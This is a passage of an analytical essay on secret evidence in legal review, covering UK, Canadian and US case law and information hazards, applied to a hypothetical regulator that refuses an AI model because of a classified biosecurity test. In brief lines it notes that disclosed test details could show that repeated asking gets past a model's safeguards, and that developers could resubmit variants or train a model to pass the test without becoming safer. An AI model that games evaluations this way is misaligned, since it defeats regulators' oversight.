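The government has been slower with its annual reports on closed procedures. Ouseley thought each report should appear no later than about six months after the end of the reporting year. The report for the year to June 2024 took about 20 months, and the next took about 12. Relations between advocates and the government also remain poor. In January 2026, government lawyers took documents from an advocate's safe, and the dispute went to court.

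### What the results can show

The outcomes in Ouseley's list are hard to interpret. The list includes eight challenges to decisions to refuse or cancel passports in which the court allowed a closed procedure. Judges dismissed five. A sixth claimant lost on his open grounds and withdrew the rest, and a seventh dropped the case. The eighth also withdrew, but according to the list the government issued a passport. A count of judgments alone would therefore include no successful claimants, although the eighth seems to have got what he or she wanted.

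These figures don't show that special advocates are ineffective, because the government may defend only its strongest cases to judgment, and the suspicions may have been right. The closed judgments might show how narrowly the cases were decided, but the public can't read them. Even if it could, they would leave out anything that neither the advocate nor the judge thought to ask about.

The clearest example of closed evidence helping a claimant is the Campaign Against Arms Trade's challenge to British licences for arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Ouseley says the campaign could win in the Court of Appeal in 2019 only because closed material overcame this presumption. Chamberlain, who had represented the campaign in the open hearings, also thought it would probably have lost without a closed procedure.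 A closed hearing can therefore help the weaker side, but it is unclear how much the special advocates contributed, because the documents might have persuaded the judges anyway.

In a later case, Eric Kind challenged the National Crime Agency's refusal to give him high-level security clearance. He succeeded on one ground in 2021, and the court quashed the refusal. The main hearing took place only 13 months after the application for a closed procedure, so not every case takes years. The judge also gave a closed judgment, so here too outsiders can't tell what the special advocate contributed.

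Claims for damages provide even less evidence. Ministers had wanted the Act partly so that they could fight such claims, but by the time of the review no claim with a closed procedure had gone to trial. The special advocates said this showed the Act had failed in its purpose. Ouseley called that an oversimplification, because both sides might have settled with better information than before, and the settlement terms were confidential.

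He also noticed that many settlements came after the parties knew what the government would have to disclose but before it had disclosed it. The special advocates may have won the argument over disclosure, leading the government to pay rather than disclose. If so, some of their greatest successes appear in the record only as confidential settlements. But the government may just have wanted to avoid the cost of a trial, and we can't tell from the list which explanation is right.

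Special advocates may also help even when they don't change who wins. In more than a dozen entries on the list, the excluded party received further open material after the advocate had seen the closed file. For example, a claimant might learn the date of an alleged meeting and could then answer that part of the case. The list doesn't record whether the advocate obtained the material, the judge ordered it or the government volunteered it.

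### What money and rules can't mend

Most of the practical failings can be remedied without showing the excluded party any secrets. The last column of the table gives what would remain in the invented developer's case even if the government paid for every remedy.

| Failing | Possible remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor support | More cleared staff, regular training and secure rooms | Advocates would still depend on the government for funding |
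| Closed judgments that are hard to find | A database that both sides' cleared lawyers can search | The developer couldn't read rulings that affect its case |
| Late disclosure | Fixed deadlines, with penalties for missing them | Some of the most important details might stay closed |
| Delay | More cleared judges and court staff | There would still be two sets of hearings and security checks |
| No technical help | A paid panel of cleared experts with access to the model | The experts couldn't freely question the developer's engineers |
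| Few witnesses | Earlier disclosure of what the government alleges | Nobody could look for witnesses to an allegation that stayed secret |
| No instructions | Quick clearance by officials outside the case | The advocate couldn't ask a question that would itself reveal a secret |

The panel of experts would probably help an AI developer most, and would cost little compared with the value of a major model. The experts would need to be independent of the regulator, and an advocate should be able to consult them without first telling the government which part of the test looks weak. All of this could be done without changing the rule that the developer can't see the closed material.

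Some of the unfairness comes from the exclusion itself. The developer can't judge whether its special advocate did a good job, and it can't dismiss an advocate who has misunderstood the evidence, because it doesn't know about the misunderstanding. An honest, skilful advocate is less likely to make such a mistake, but the developer has to take the advocate's honesty and skill on trust.

The other problem is that nobody has all the knowledge needed to answer the case. Suppose the closed file records a series of dangerous answers on one afternoon in March. The developer knows that a fault switched off its filters for three hours that day. The advocate doesn't know about the fault, so doesn't ask about it. The developer doesn't know when the regulator ran the test, so it has no reason to mention the fault. A better-funded advocate with an excellent expert could still miss the connection, but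 the developer would see it at once if the government disclosed the date.

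## How much must the affected party be told?

Whether the regulator must tell the hypothetical developer the date of its test depends on the country and on how badly the refusal hurts the developer. In Britain, any requirement to disclose at least a gist of the secret reasons comes from human rights law that judges developed in cases about terrorism suspects.

### Enough to do more than deny

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom ministers suspected of terrorism and heard their appeals partly in closed session. Eleven of them complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that a special advocate could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. The court's example was an allegation that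 a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, which he could answer with an alibi without knowing who had informed on him.

A few months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). These orders restricted people whom the Home Secretary reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism, and the harshest came close to house arrest. Lord Phillips held that the person must know enough about the allegations to instruct the special advocate on them, but need not know the sources or details of the evidence. If the open case consists only of general assertions, and the case against the person rests solely or decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair however strong that material is.

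One of the men, known as AE, had learned that the Security Service believed he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training and activities before he came to Britain. He could deny this but had no way to disprove it, and his special advocate couldn't supply an explanation that only AE knew.

The government wanted judges to be able to ask whether telling the person more would have made any difference. In the court below, Lord Justice Sedley had called it "seductively easy" to conclude that a case has no answer after hearing only one side. Lord Phillips was less worried about wrong results, because reasonable suspicion is a low threshold and some secret evidence would meet it whatever the suspect said. He still supported a firm rule, because judges often couldn't tell evidence of that kind from facts with an innocent explanation, and because the suspect, his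 family and the public would otherwise have to take justice on trust. The developer's fault in March is one such innocent explanation, and a judge who didn't know about it might think a long list of dangerous answers was conclusive.

Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because Britain was bound to accept the Strasbourg court's rulings. He thought that evidence which looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, and that the rule might destroy the system of control orders.

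A minister can still refuse to disclose the material, as under the later Justice and Security Act, but the court will quash the order if she can't justify it without that material. The Home Secretary later revoked AF's control order instead of telling him more. But Baroness Hale had remarked in an earlier case that authorities elsewhere, "if pushed", found they could disclose more than they had first thought.

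### A job, a bank and a border

Not everyone in a closed hearing has a right to this minimum. In August 2006, police investigating a plot to attack transatlantic flights arrested the brother and cousin of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer. They released the brother without charge, but a court later convicted the cousin. Nothing suggested that Tariq was involved, but the Home Office withdrew his security clearance because it feared his associates might press him to abuse his position. He claimed race and religious discrimination, and the Home Office wanted to defend itself partly with closed material.

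In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), eight of the nine UK Supreme Court justices held that Tariq had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence. Lord Mance stressed that the state was defending itself against Tariq's claim for damages, not trying to lock him up. Lord Dyson gave a more practical reason. The tribunal had to decide whether discrimination had influenced the Home Office's decision, not whether Tariq was telling the truth about his relatives, and a judge and special advocate could investigate that largely without his help.

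Lord Dyson's reason would apply to some disputes about AI. If a developer complained that the regulator had tested its model more harshly than a rival's, a special advocate could compare the regulator's files on the two models without instructions from the developer. But the advocate would need to know what the developer knows to argue that the test itself was wrong.

Lord Kerr dissented. He couldn't see why a fair trial should require less disclosure in some types of case than in others, since losing a livelihood may be as devastating as having one's assets frozen. If the state really couldn't share its secret, he preferred that the court refuse to try the case, as it had with the police informer's claim, so that neither side would benefit from the secret. That would not help the developer, because the regulator's refusal would stand if no court heard the challenge.

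Companies can qualify for the higher standard. In 2011 and 2012 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Iranian banks, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. When Bank Mellat challenged the orders, the Treasury argued that the minimum in *AF* applied only if personal liberty or something equally fundamental was at stake. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2015), because restrictions on doing business can be as serious for a bank as restrictions on liberty are for a person. The bank estimated that an earlier order with a similar ban had cost it about $25 million a year in revenue.

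The bank therefore had to receive enough information "not merely to deny but to refute" the essential allegations, as far as they could be refuted. The Treasury's gists were mostly general, with only two specific examples. One was a payment of tens of millions of euros, ordered by Iran's atomic energy organisation in early 2011, which passed from Bank Mellat to another Iranian bank. Bank Mellat's lawyers said that even this was too vague for the bank to identify and investigate the payment.

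The Treasury replied that its case was about the Iranian banking system as a whole, so it didn't have to give details about individual banks. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that if the Treasury relied on specific allegations, the bank was entitled to sufficient information about them, even if they concerned other banks and the bank probably couldn't answer them. The judges concluded that the Treasury had to disclose more, but gave their detailed reasons in a closed judgment.

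This victory didn't get the bank a quick answer. The last of the orders ended in January 2013, but the High Court's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* records a hearing in July 2017 on whether the Treasury could withhold closed material. European Sanctions' *Administrative Court re-determines disclosure issues in Bank Mellat damages action* (2017) reported a new ruling on disclosure that November. A developer could likewise win the right to a proper gist but receive it long after demand for its model had ended.

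The EU's highest court had already required some disclosure in the *Kadi* sanctions cases when it ruled on a border decision in *ZZ* (2013). Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality on security grounds that it kept largely secret. The court held that the state must always tell him the essence of the grounds, but could withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger security. English judges have since limited the ruling, holding in *Kiani* (2015) that it depended on its context and did not set a general standard.

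A British court would probably treat the developer more like Bank Mellat than like Tariq, because the refusal keeps the developer's product off the market and the dispute is about facts on which it could give useful instructions. The regulator could answer that the developer can still sell its other models, whereas Bank Mellat lost access to the whole British financial sector. A hospital that had planned to use the model would have a weaker claim to a gist, because the regulator has made no allegation against it.

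### Canada puts the cost on the state

The Supreme Court of Canada set a similar minimum under the Canadian constitution. In *Charkaoui* (2007), it said that a person whose liberty is in jeopardy must know the case they have to meet. In *Harkat* (2014), it held that even with special advocates, someone named in a certificate must be told enough to give meaningful instructions to their own lawyers and meaningful guidance to the special advocates.

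If ministers can't safely disclose that much, they must withdraw the information, even if their case then fails. The court still found that Mohamed Harkat had received enough information, and upheld the certificate against him. In both Canada and Britain, a government that keeps too much secret may lose the case. This gives officials a reason to draft a better gist. The developer would have no such reason if the court applied the *Tariq* standard.

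### What American firms can demand

American courts have required the government to show the affected party the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects in Oregon near a US Navy training site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the projects. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them, but neither he nor CFIUS showed the company the evidence.

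In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had deprived Ralls of its property without due process. The court said the government should have told the company what it was doing, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before the president decided. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the court held that this did not bar complaints about the procedure. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether Ralls could have rebutted the evidence.

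Anthropic might have used *Ralls* against the June order, since a constitutional claim was one of the few challenges the export-control law allowed. If the Amazon report was unclassified, the company could have argued that Commerce had to show it the report before acting. Commerce could have replied that the danger was too urgent to wait, or that the company has no property right in serving foreign customers. Judges can disagree about whether a company received proper notice, as they did over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic.

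The *Ralls* rule is easy to apply but has little to do with what a company needs to know. If the regulator's file contained a press cutting about the developer and a classified test report, the developer could see the cutting but not the report. The *AF* rule requires telling the person enough to answer the allegation, so a government can't satisfy it just by handing over everything that isn't secret.

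It remains unclear how far American judges may rely on classified evidence that the affected party can't see. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the US market. The government defended the law partly with classified filings that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see, and the company objected. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, saying it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

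The public case was that China might obtain data on some 170 million American users. The justices found that sufficient, so they didn't have to decide whether a company can lose because of evidence its lawyers have never seen. A court can't avoid that question in the same way if a regulator's entire public case is that a classified test found something dangerous.

### Three gists of one test

Suppose the closed file in the invented case records that on March 12 the regulator's staff tested build 14 of the model with 40 questions about making a certain class of virus more dangerous. They asked each question 100 times and counted it as failed if graders marked any of the 100 answers as dangerous. The model failed 12 of the 40 questions. The regulator could write a one-line gist, a dated gist or a technical gist.

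| Gist | Errors the developer could expose | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|
| One-line: "A classified test found that the model gives dangerous biological help." | None in the test itself | The model may be worth stealing |
| Dated: "On March 12, with its filters on, build 14 gave dangerous answers about one named class of virus." | The testers used the wrong version, or the filters weren't working that day | The subject on which the safeguards failed |
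| Technical: the dated gist, plus the number of questions and repeats, the rule for failing a question, the threshold for refusal and the graders' known error rate | The scoring exaggerates the danger, or the result doesn't meet the threshold | Asking again may get past the safeguards |

The one-line gist leaves the developer in the same position as AE. The developer can publish clean results from its own tests, but the regulator can always reply that its staff asked different questions. If the refusal depends on the secret test, this gist would fail the *AF* standard.

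The dated gist is much like the allegation about the training camp. The developer can check its records for March 12, find the three hours when its filters were down and send the records to the court. It can also say that it never meant to release build 14. A judge might well decide that this gist meets the legal minimum, because the regulator has made a specific allegation and withheld only the evidence for it.

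But the developer still couldn't tell whether the scoring was sound. In security cases, courts distinguish the allegation, which the person must be told, from the evidence, which can stay secret. Sir Duncan Ouseley, who applied this distinction as a judge in the Bank Mellat case, called it at times "wholly illusory". The distinction is especially hard to maintain for a scientific test, because "the model gave dangerous answers" partly describes how the graders marked those answers. Lord Hope's remark in *AF* that "detail must be met with detail" suggests that a court could require more disclosure.

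With the technical gist, the developer could make an argument that needs no biology. The testers collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions. If the graders wrongly marked one harmless answer in 280 as dangerous, at random, they would make only about 14 mistakes across the 4,000 answers. But each question would have a 30% chance of at least one mistake, because 1 − (279/280)<sup>100</sup> is about 0.30. The model would then fail about 12 questions even if it had never given a dangerous answer. The regulator would have to show that its graders were more accurate than that, or that the answers marked dangerous clustered on particular questions in a way that chance couldn't explain.

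The developer still couldn't prove some errors. Without seeing an answer, it can't show that the answer left out a vital step or repeated a textbook, so a cleared scientist would have to check.

If the regulator gives the developer the technical gist in confidence and publishes only the one-line version, what an outsider could learn from the gist matters less. The courts developed the *AF* minimum so that the affected party could answer, which doesn't require the public to see everything the party receives. In a terrorism case, the state may be hiding its sources from the affected party. The developer, by contrast, already has the model and could produce similar answers, so telling it which subject the testers chose adds little danger. It could still leak the gist, or train its next model to do well on that subject without making it safer in general.

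### When a summary would give the secret away

Officials may reply that some hazards can't be summarised safely. Lord Hope accepted in *AF* that in some cases the details could not be separated from their sources. Hazard information can create a similar problem even when there is no human source. Suppose the model had proposed a cheap substitute for a tightly controlled ingredient. The sentence "The model suggested a substitute for a controlled ingredient" doesn't name the substitute, but readers would learn that one exists and might start looking for it. A vaguer sentence would be safe, but it would leave the developer with the one-line gist again.

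This is a good reason to withhold what the model said, but usually not to withhold how the regulator tested it. The regulator could disclose that the refusal rests on a single answer, that three graders marked it separately and agreed, and that people with a search engine failed to find the same idea in two days. It could also publish the threshold and how often the test flags models known to be harmless. None of these facts would help anyone identify the ingredient, and each would give the developer something to dispute. If the regulator had used one grader and no comparison group, for example, the developer could argue that the finding was too weak to justify a refusal.

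Disclosing thresholds and error rates carries some risk. If a regulator reveals that its test misses one dangerous model in five, a dishonest developer might submit slightly different versions until one passes. Developers who know the exact threshold might also aim just below it. The regulator could address both risks by limiting resubmissions and changing its questions, and could then still disclose the method.

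Officials' first view of what they can disclose isn't always reliable either. In Tariq's case, a minister had one paragraph of the employment tribunal's reasons shortened and another removed, but the full text came out less than two months after the edited version. Lord Mance thought the changed paragraphs did not seem likely to affect national security. In the Bank Mellat appeal, the Treasury and the special advocates agreed after the hearing to open parts of a judgment that had been closed.

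In some cases, there may still be no safe gist that would let the developer answer the finding. Under the *AF* rule, the regulator would then have to disclose more or stop relying on the test, and without the test the refusal would probably fail. Lord Hoffmann's objection is strongest here, because the court might put a dangerous model on the market to protect the fairness of a hearing. But the regulator, unlike the Home Secretary in AF's case, can produce new evidence that it can describe. For example, it could test whether the model helps people work with a harmless microbe that requires similar laboratory skills, and disclose every question and answer. The developer could then check the whole test, although it might reasonably argue that skill with a harmless microbe doesn't prove danger with a harmful one. English judges can suspend a quashing order, which would keep the model off the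 market while the regulator ran the new test.

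## How can anyone check that the information had to be secret?

When the invented regulator says that a full account of its test would help someone make a weapon, it is predicting what readers would do with that account, and the prediction can be wrong, just as the test can. Courts usually give such predictions great weight, and special advocates rarely defeat one unless they find the same material online. With hazard information, judges could check more than they usually do, because the prediction depends partly on what scientists outside the government already know.

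### Knowledge that any capable reader can use

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition is broad enough to cover spoiling the end of a film, but some of his categories fit information about weapons well.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. In the invented case, the model's full answer is a data hazard, and the bare statement that a controlled ingredient has a substitute is an idea hazard.

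Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from, so a government that openly worries about one of them shortens the search. A developer therefore can't defeat a secrecy claim just by showing that the information is publicly available. But Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable.

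Hazard information differs from the secrets that closed hearings were designed to protect. The name of an informer inside a terrorist group is useful mainly to that group, nobody can work it out from scientific journals, and it stays dangerous for as long as the group could take revenge. A method for making a virus more dangerous is useful to anyone with the right skills. Another laboratory may discover it next month, and hiding it would then protect fewer people. A new vaccine could also make the method less dangerous, or cheaper equipment could make it more dangerous.

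A judge can ask other scientists whether a method is new, but has to rely largely on the agency that runs an informer to know whether he is at risk. A method may also stop being new, so a secrecy claim that was right when it was made may be wrong months later.

### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

On February 27, 1979, the US Department of Energy received an article from the American magazine *The Progressive*, with a request to check its technical accuracy. The article, by a freelancer named Howard Morland, described how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials decided that a significant portion was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused. The government sued on March 8 and got a temporary ban on publication the next day.

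Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, then had to decide whether to extend the ban. Both sides had read the article, so the magazine, unlike the invented developer, didn't have to guess what the secret was. The two sides disagreed only about what effect publishing it would have.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. It printed affidavits under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*, in which witnesses said an independent panel might well agree that many competent scientists could work out the main idea from public documents. The government replied that some of the facts were public but nobody had published them together. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article's design ideas did not appear in the open literature.

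Warren found that some of the ideas were not public. He accepted that an expert can learn a lot from scraps of information, as G. I. Taylor did when he calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But he thought that knowing which scraps mattered took skill, and that Morland's article would save a reader that work. The article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner, though it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists.

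Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as evidence that the information was hard to find. The evidence is weak because, by his own account, building the bomb also requires a large industry. A country could have discovered the ideas and still been unable to build one.

He decided the case mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped publication, he would damage press freedom, but someone could later correct the mistake. If he wrongly allowed it, he might contribute to a nuclear war. The argument is reasonable, but a government could use it to win almost any case by describing a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely. The argument also assumes that secrecy itself can't cause deaths.

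Warren considered appointing his own experts but decided they would only add to the opinions he already had. Yet he wrote that wise and patriotic people had reached opposite conclusions, which seems a good reason to want an expert whom neither side had chosen. On March 26 he offered the parties a panel of five mediators with security clearance: two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have had ten days to work through the disputed passages. The offer required both sides' consent and didn't get it, so he issued the injunction.

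The injunction didn't keep the information secret for long. Other newspapers published it, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeal court ruled on whether Warren had been right. The ban had stopped working by then, but that doesn't show the article was harmless, since it may have saved some country time.

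The lawsuit may also have made the article more useful. Morland had no official confirmation that he had understood the bomb correctly, but Warren wrote in his published findings that the article was more accurate and detailed than anything previously in print. A foreign weapons scientist who read those findings would have known the article was worth getting.

### Two papers about bird flu

In the autumn of 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two papers that the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering. The papers described how Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people.

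The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board feared a deliberate attack and also feared that full publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely. The second fear is close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

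The journals would consider cutting the details only if the people who needed them for flu surveillance and research could still get them. The government started to design a system for giving vetted readers access, but four months later it still didn't have one. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions American and Dutch restrictions on exporting sensitive information as one obstacle.

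The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, in closed session. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members read revised versions of both papers, saw unpublished data about the virus in nature, questioned the scientists and received a classified briefing. One of the scientists clarified that the altered virus could spread through the air but had killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways.

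This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the advice, according to NIH (2012).

The 12 thought the revised paper would not enable anyone to misuse the research soon, and that the mutations might help health officials recognise dangerous strains. They also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to keep useful health information to itself. The other six had read the same paper and heard the same briefing, but concluded that it would directly enable misuse soon. They doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations, or that viruses in nature would evolve the same way.

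The board had different papers and more evidence in front of it at the second vote, so that vote was not necessarily an admission that the first advice was wrong. The board also knew by then that no safe channel existed for sharing the details, which made the alternative to publication worse than it had hoped. The majority did not cite this in its stated findings as a reason for publishing, but it may have influenced some votes, since withholding the details would have kept them from flu researchers as well as attackers.

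In this case, the researchers who wanted to publish could explain their own work to the people judging it, so no special advocate had to guess what Fouchier would have said about his ferret experiments. The board could also publish its vote and the reasons on each side, so outsiders could see that the experts disagreed, and roughly why, without learning the disputed details.

### A leak that nobody could mention

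In early 2022, someone working for the British government accidentally released a dataset about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after the Taliban took power. It contained personal details of more than 33,000 applicants, according to the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025). The ministry learned in August 2023 that part of it was on Facebook. Brooker (2025) reports in *Afghan data breach super injunction 'deeply disturbing' for press freedom* that one journalist contacted the ministry about the leak on August 17 and another on August 22.

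The ministry applied for an injunction. On September 1 the judge, Mr Justice Robin Knowles, went further and granted a super-injunction, which banned everyone in the world from revealing the leak or the existence of the ban. Ben Wallace, who was defence secretary when the ministry discovered the leak, later told MPs that he had wanted only a time-limited injunction, according to The Independent's *Afghan data breach superinjunction 'shouldn't have been used' says Sir Ben Wallace*.

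The names were unusual hazard information, because no scientist could have rediscovered them. But the argument for hiding the leak relied on an attention hazard. The ministry said that the Taliban might not know about the dataset, that news of the leak would make them look for it, and that they might then kill or injure thousands of people whom Britain couldn't protect.

The case soon passed to Mr Justice Chamberlain, the former special advocate. Media organisations that knew of the order could attend some of the private hearings, and special advocates represented them in the closed ones. In November 2023 he warned that the order had created a "scrutiny vacuum" around major government decisions, but he kept it in place so that officials could make a plan to protect people. In February 2024 he extended it again and ordered the ministry to send a witness for questioning.

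After two days of evidence that spring, he decided to end the order. By then the government had offered to relocate about 20,000 people at a cost of several billion pounds, and neither voters nor most of Parliament knew. He thought the order was probably protecting the people Britain planned to move, though there was a significant chance it was endangering some of them. He judged that its overall effect on the larger group who would stay behind was likely to be harmful, because they couldn't take precautions against a leak they had never heard of. Warren's argument about unequal risks doesn't work here, because people could die if the order was wrongly kept or wrongly ended.

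The Court of Appeal reversed him on July 26, 2024, and the order stayed in force for almost another year. The government asked Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant who had taken no part in the earlier decisions, to review the policy, and his report reached the judge on June 25, 2025. Rimmer concluded that the Taliban already had so much other data that getting this dataset was unlikely to change anyone's risk substantially, and that they were unlikely to target people merely for being on the list. In the court's view, this fundamentally undermined the evidence both courts had relied on. The order ended on July 15.

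Special advocates for several Afghans on the list asked the judge to let their clients' ordinary lawyers learn about the leak before he lifted the order. In *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and others*, Chamberlain (2025) refused because the news would probably have reached the Taliban in a disorderly way. He also thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that anyone could successfully challenge the new assessment. He may well have been right, but the courts had relied on one government assessment to impose the secrecy and another to end it, and the people whose lives were at stake had not been able to respond to either.

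Rimmer's assessment is still disputed. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) reports that academics have linked 49 deaths to the leak. If they are correct, the dataset was more dangerous than he thought. But the Taliban had other ways to identify people, so it is hard to show that the leak caused a particular death.

In July 2026 the parliamentary Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but found that the order lasted far longer than anyone had first envisaged. Lebanon24's *فشل متوقع.. تحقيق يكشف فضيحة تسريب بيانات 18.5 ألف أفغاني*, which draws on the BBC, reports that the planned period was four months. It adds that a later defence secretary, Grant Shapps, had opposed telling even his opposition counterpart in confidence.

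### What a reviewer should ask

Judges and experts in these cases could often read the secret information and still struggled to judge whether it had to be secret, because they couldn't tell from reading a dangerous document how much more harm would follow if others read it too. A reviewer of the invented regulator's claim would have to compare what an attacker could do with and without the withheld material.

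The reviewer could check whether the information is already public by giving two cleared biologists the regulator's question, without the model's answer, and seeing whether they find the same answer in the open literature within a week. If they do, the regulator has a much weaker case for keeping the answer secret. It may still be able to show an attention hazard, meaning that pointing people to the public information would itself be dangerous, so the developer should send its own list of public sources to the reviewer in confidence. Anthropic made this kind of argument about Fable 5 when it replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

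If the answer isn't public, the reviewer should ask how much extra help it gives, to whom, and for how long. An answer that saves an expert team a day matters less than one that lets a beginner do an expert's work. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) lists four features that may justify restricting a flu study:

- It produces a virus that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or is otherwise more dangerous, with a risk of substantial harm.
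- The harm could come soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other defences are missing or inadequate.
- Misusing the work would take little further information and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

The board left open whether a study needs all four features, and admitted that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". The list still makes it easier to see where people disagree. Much of the disagreement on the Fouchier paper was about the first feature. The majority thought the mutations did not produce a virus that both spread through the air and caused severe disease, and the minority thought they did.

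Reviewers also need to know who benefits from secrecy. In the Afghan case, the ministry that predicted the danger had also lost the data. That doesn't show that it exaggerated, but it is a good reason to have someone else estimate the danger, and the estimate changed when someone else did. If the regulator's file contains both dangerous answers and a note that its staff tested the wrong model, the reviewer should ask for the note separately, because it contains no hazard information. Companies also have commercial reasons to redact. An institution can be biased toward publication too. The National Institutes of Health had funded the H5N1 experiments, so it had some interest in seeing them published.

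Finally, the reviewer should settle when the restriction lapses. If another laboratory would probably find the same method in six months, secrecy gains officials about six months, and the reviewer should ask how they will use the time. They might warn suppliers or wait for a vaccine. In November 2023 the Afghan order had such a purpose, because officials needed time to make a plan. By the following spring they had the plan, and the ministry needed a new reason to keep the order in place.

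An expiry date on secrecy won't be enough by itself for a method that stays dangerous for decades. Requiring a new decision on that date, by people who didn't make the first one, would be safer than publishing automatically. They should have to explain what has changed since the last decision, including any new public research.

### A committee for dangerous AI findings

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, would turn several of these questions into a procedure for AI research. Researchers could publish everything, publish with the dangerous parts removed, share the sensitive parts with vetted outsiders, or delay release. Navaie compares this to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and side-effect data but not how to make the drug.

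A committee would have to approve each restriction. It would need at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and one outside expert in the field. In a company, the internal safety team could replace the outside expert if the necessary knowledge is proprietary. For claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, the committee would still need a named external reviewer. For claims used to justify releasing a model or making policy, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical experiments on people.

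For lower-stakes research, the proposal would allow a committee made up entirely of employees of the company that ran the study, because a reviewer can work for the company without having any connection to the study. The proposal also doesn't specify who chooses the members. If the lead researcher chooses them, an outsider has little reason to think that the committee would refuse a convenient restriction.

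The members would complete and sign a five-part form, and a missing part would count against the restriction. The form covers much, but not all, of what a reviewer needs to know.

| What the committee must record | What it could still leave out |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale | Whether those people could find the same thing elsewhere |
| How plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect | Harm from secrecy, for example to people who could build defences |
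| Whether redaction or limited access would reduce the danger | Whether a working system for limited access exists |
| The level of disclosure it has chosen | Who benefits from that choice |
| A date or condition for reconsidering | What happens if nobody reconsiders |

Navaie's wider code requires researchers to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, but the committee doesn't have to explain how it took these disclosures into account. The H5N1 dispute shows why the third row matters. Limited access was a sensible plan in 2011, but by the next spring no one had found a way to provide it.

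Anyone could contest a restriction on the grounds that it is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A second committee would then decide, and at least half of its members would have to be new. If the invented regulator adopted this system, the developer would know that a restriction existed and who was responsible for it, and the new members could read the test. But any returning members might be defending their own earlier decision, and the procedure sets no deadline for the second decision. An entirely new committee with a fixed deadline would require few additional resources.

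The developer might also have little information to use in contesting the restriction. The public log would include a basic reason for it, but the proposal doesn't specify how detailed that reason must be. In most cases the committee could safely describe some of its evidence, for example that two experts searched the open literature for a week and didn't find the method.

Navaie wants named signatories because people take more care when their reputations are at stake. This is probably true, but thieves and foreign agents could also learn from the log who has seen dangerous material. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard. For the most dangerous findings, it might be better to give the names to the appeal committee and publish only the signatories' qualifications and employers.

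No one has tried the procedure yet. Navaie tested the scoring system in his wider code, and two people who separately scored three papers mostly agreed, but this did not test whether two committees would agree on what to withhold. He calls the code a well-specified proposal, not a validated intervention, and expects that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. Journals and funders could reduce that disadvantage by requiring every laboratory to adopt the code. They could also start with an inexpensive trial, giving the same old restriction decisions to two separate committees and comparing the results. The 12-to-6 vote on Fouchier's paper suggests that the committees would disagree quite often.

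## Can cleared reviewers stand in for the public?

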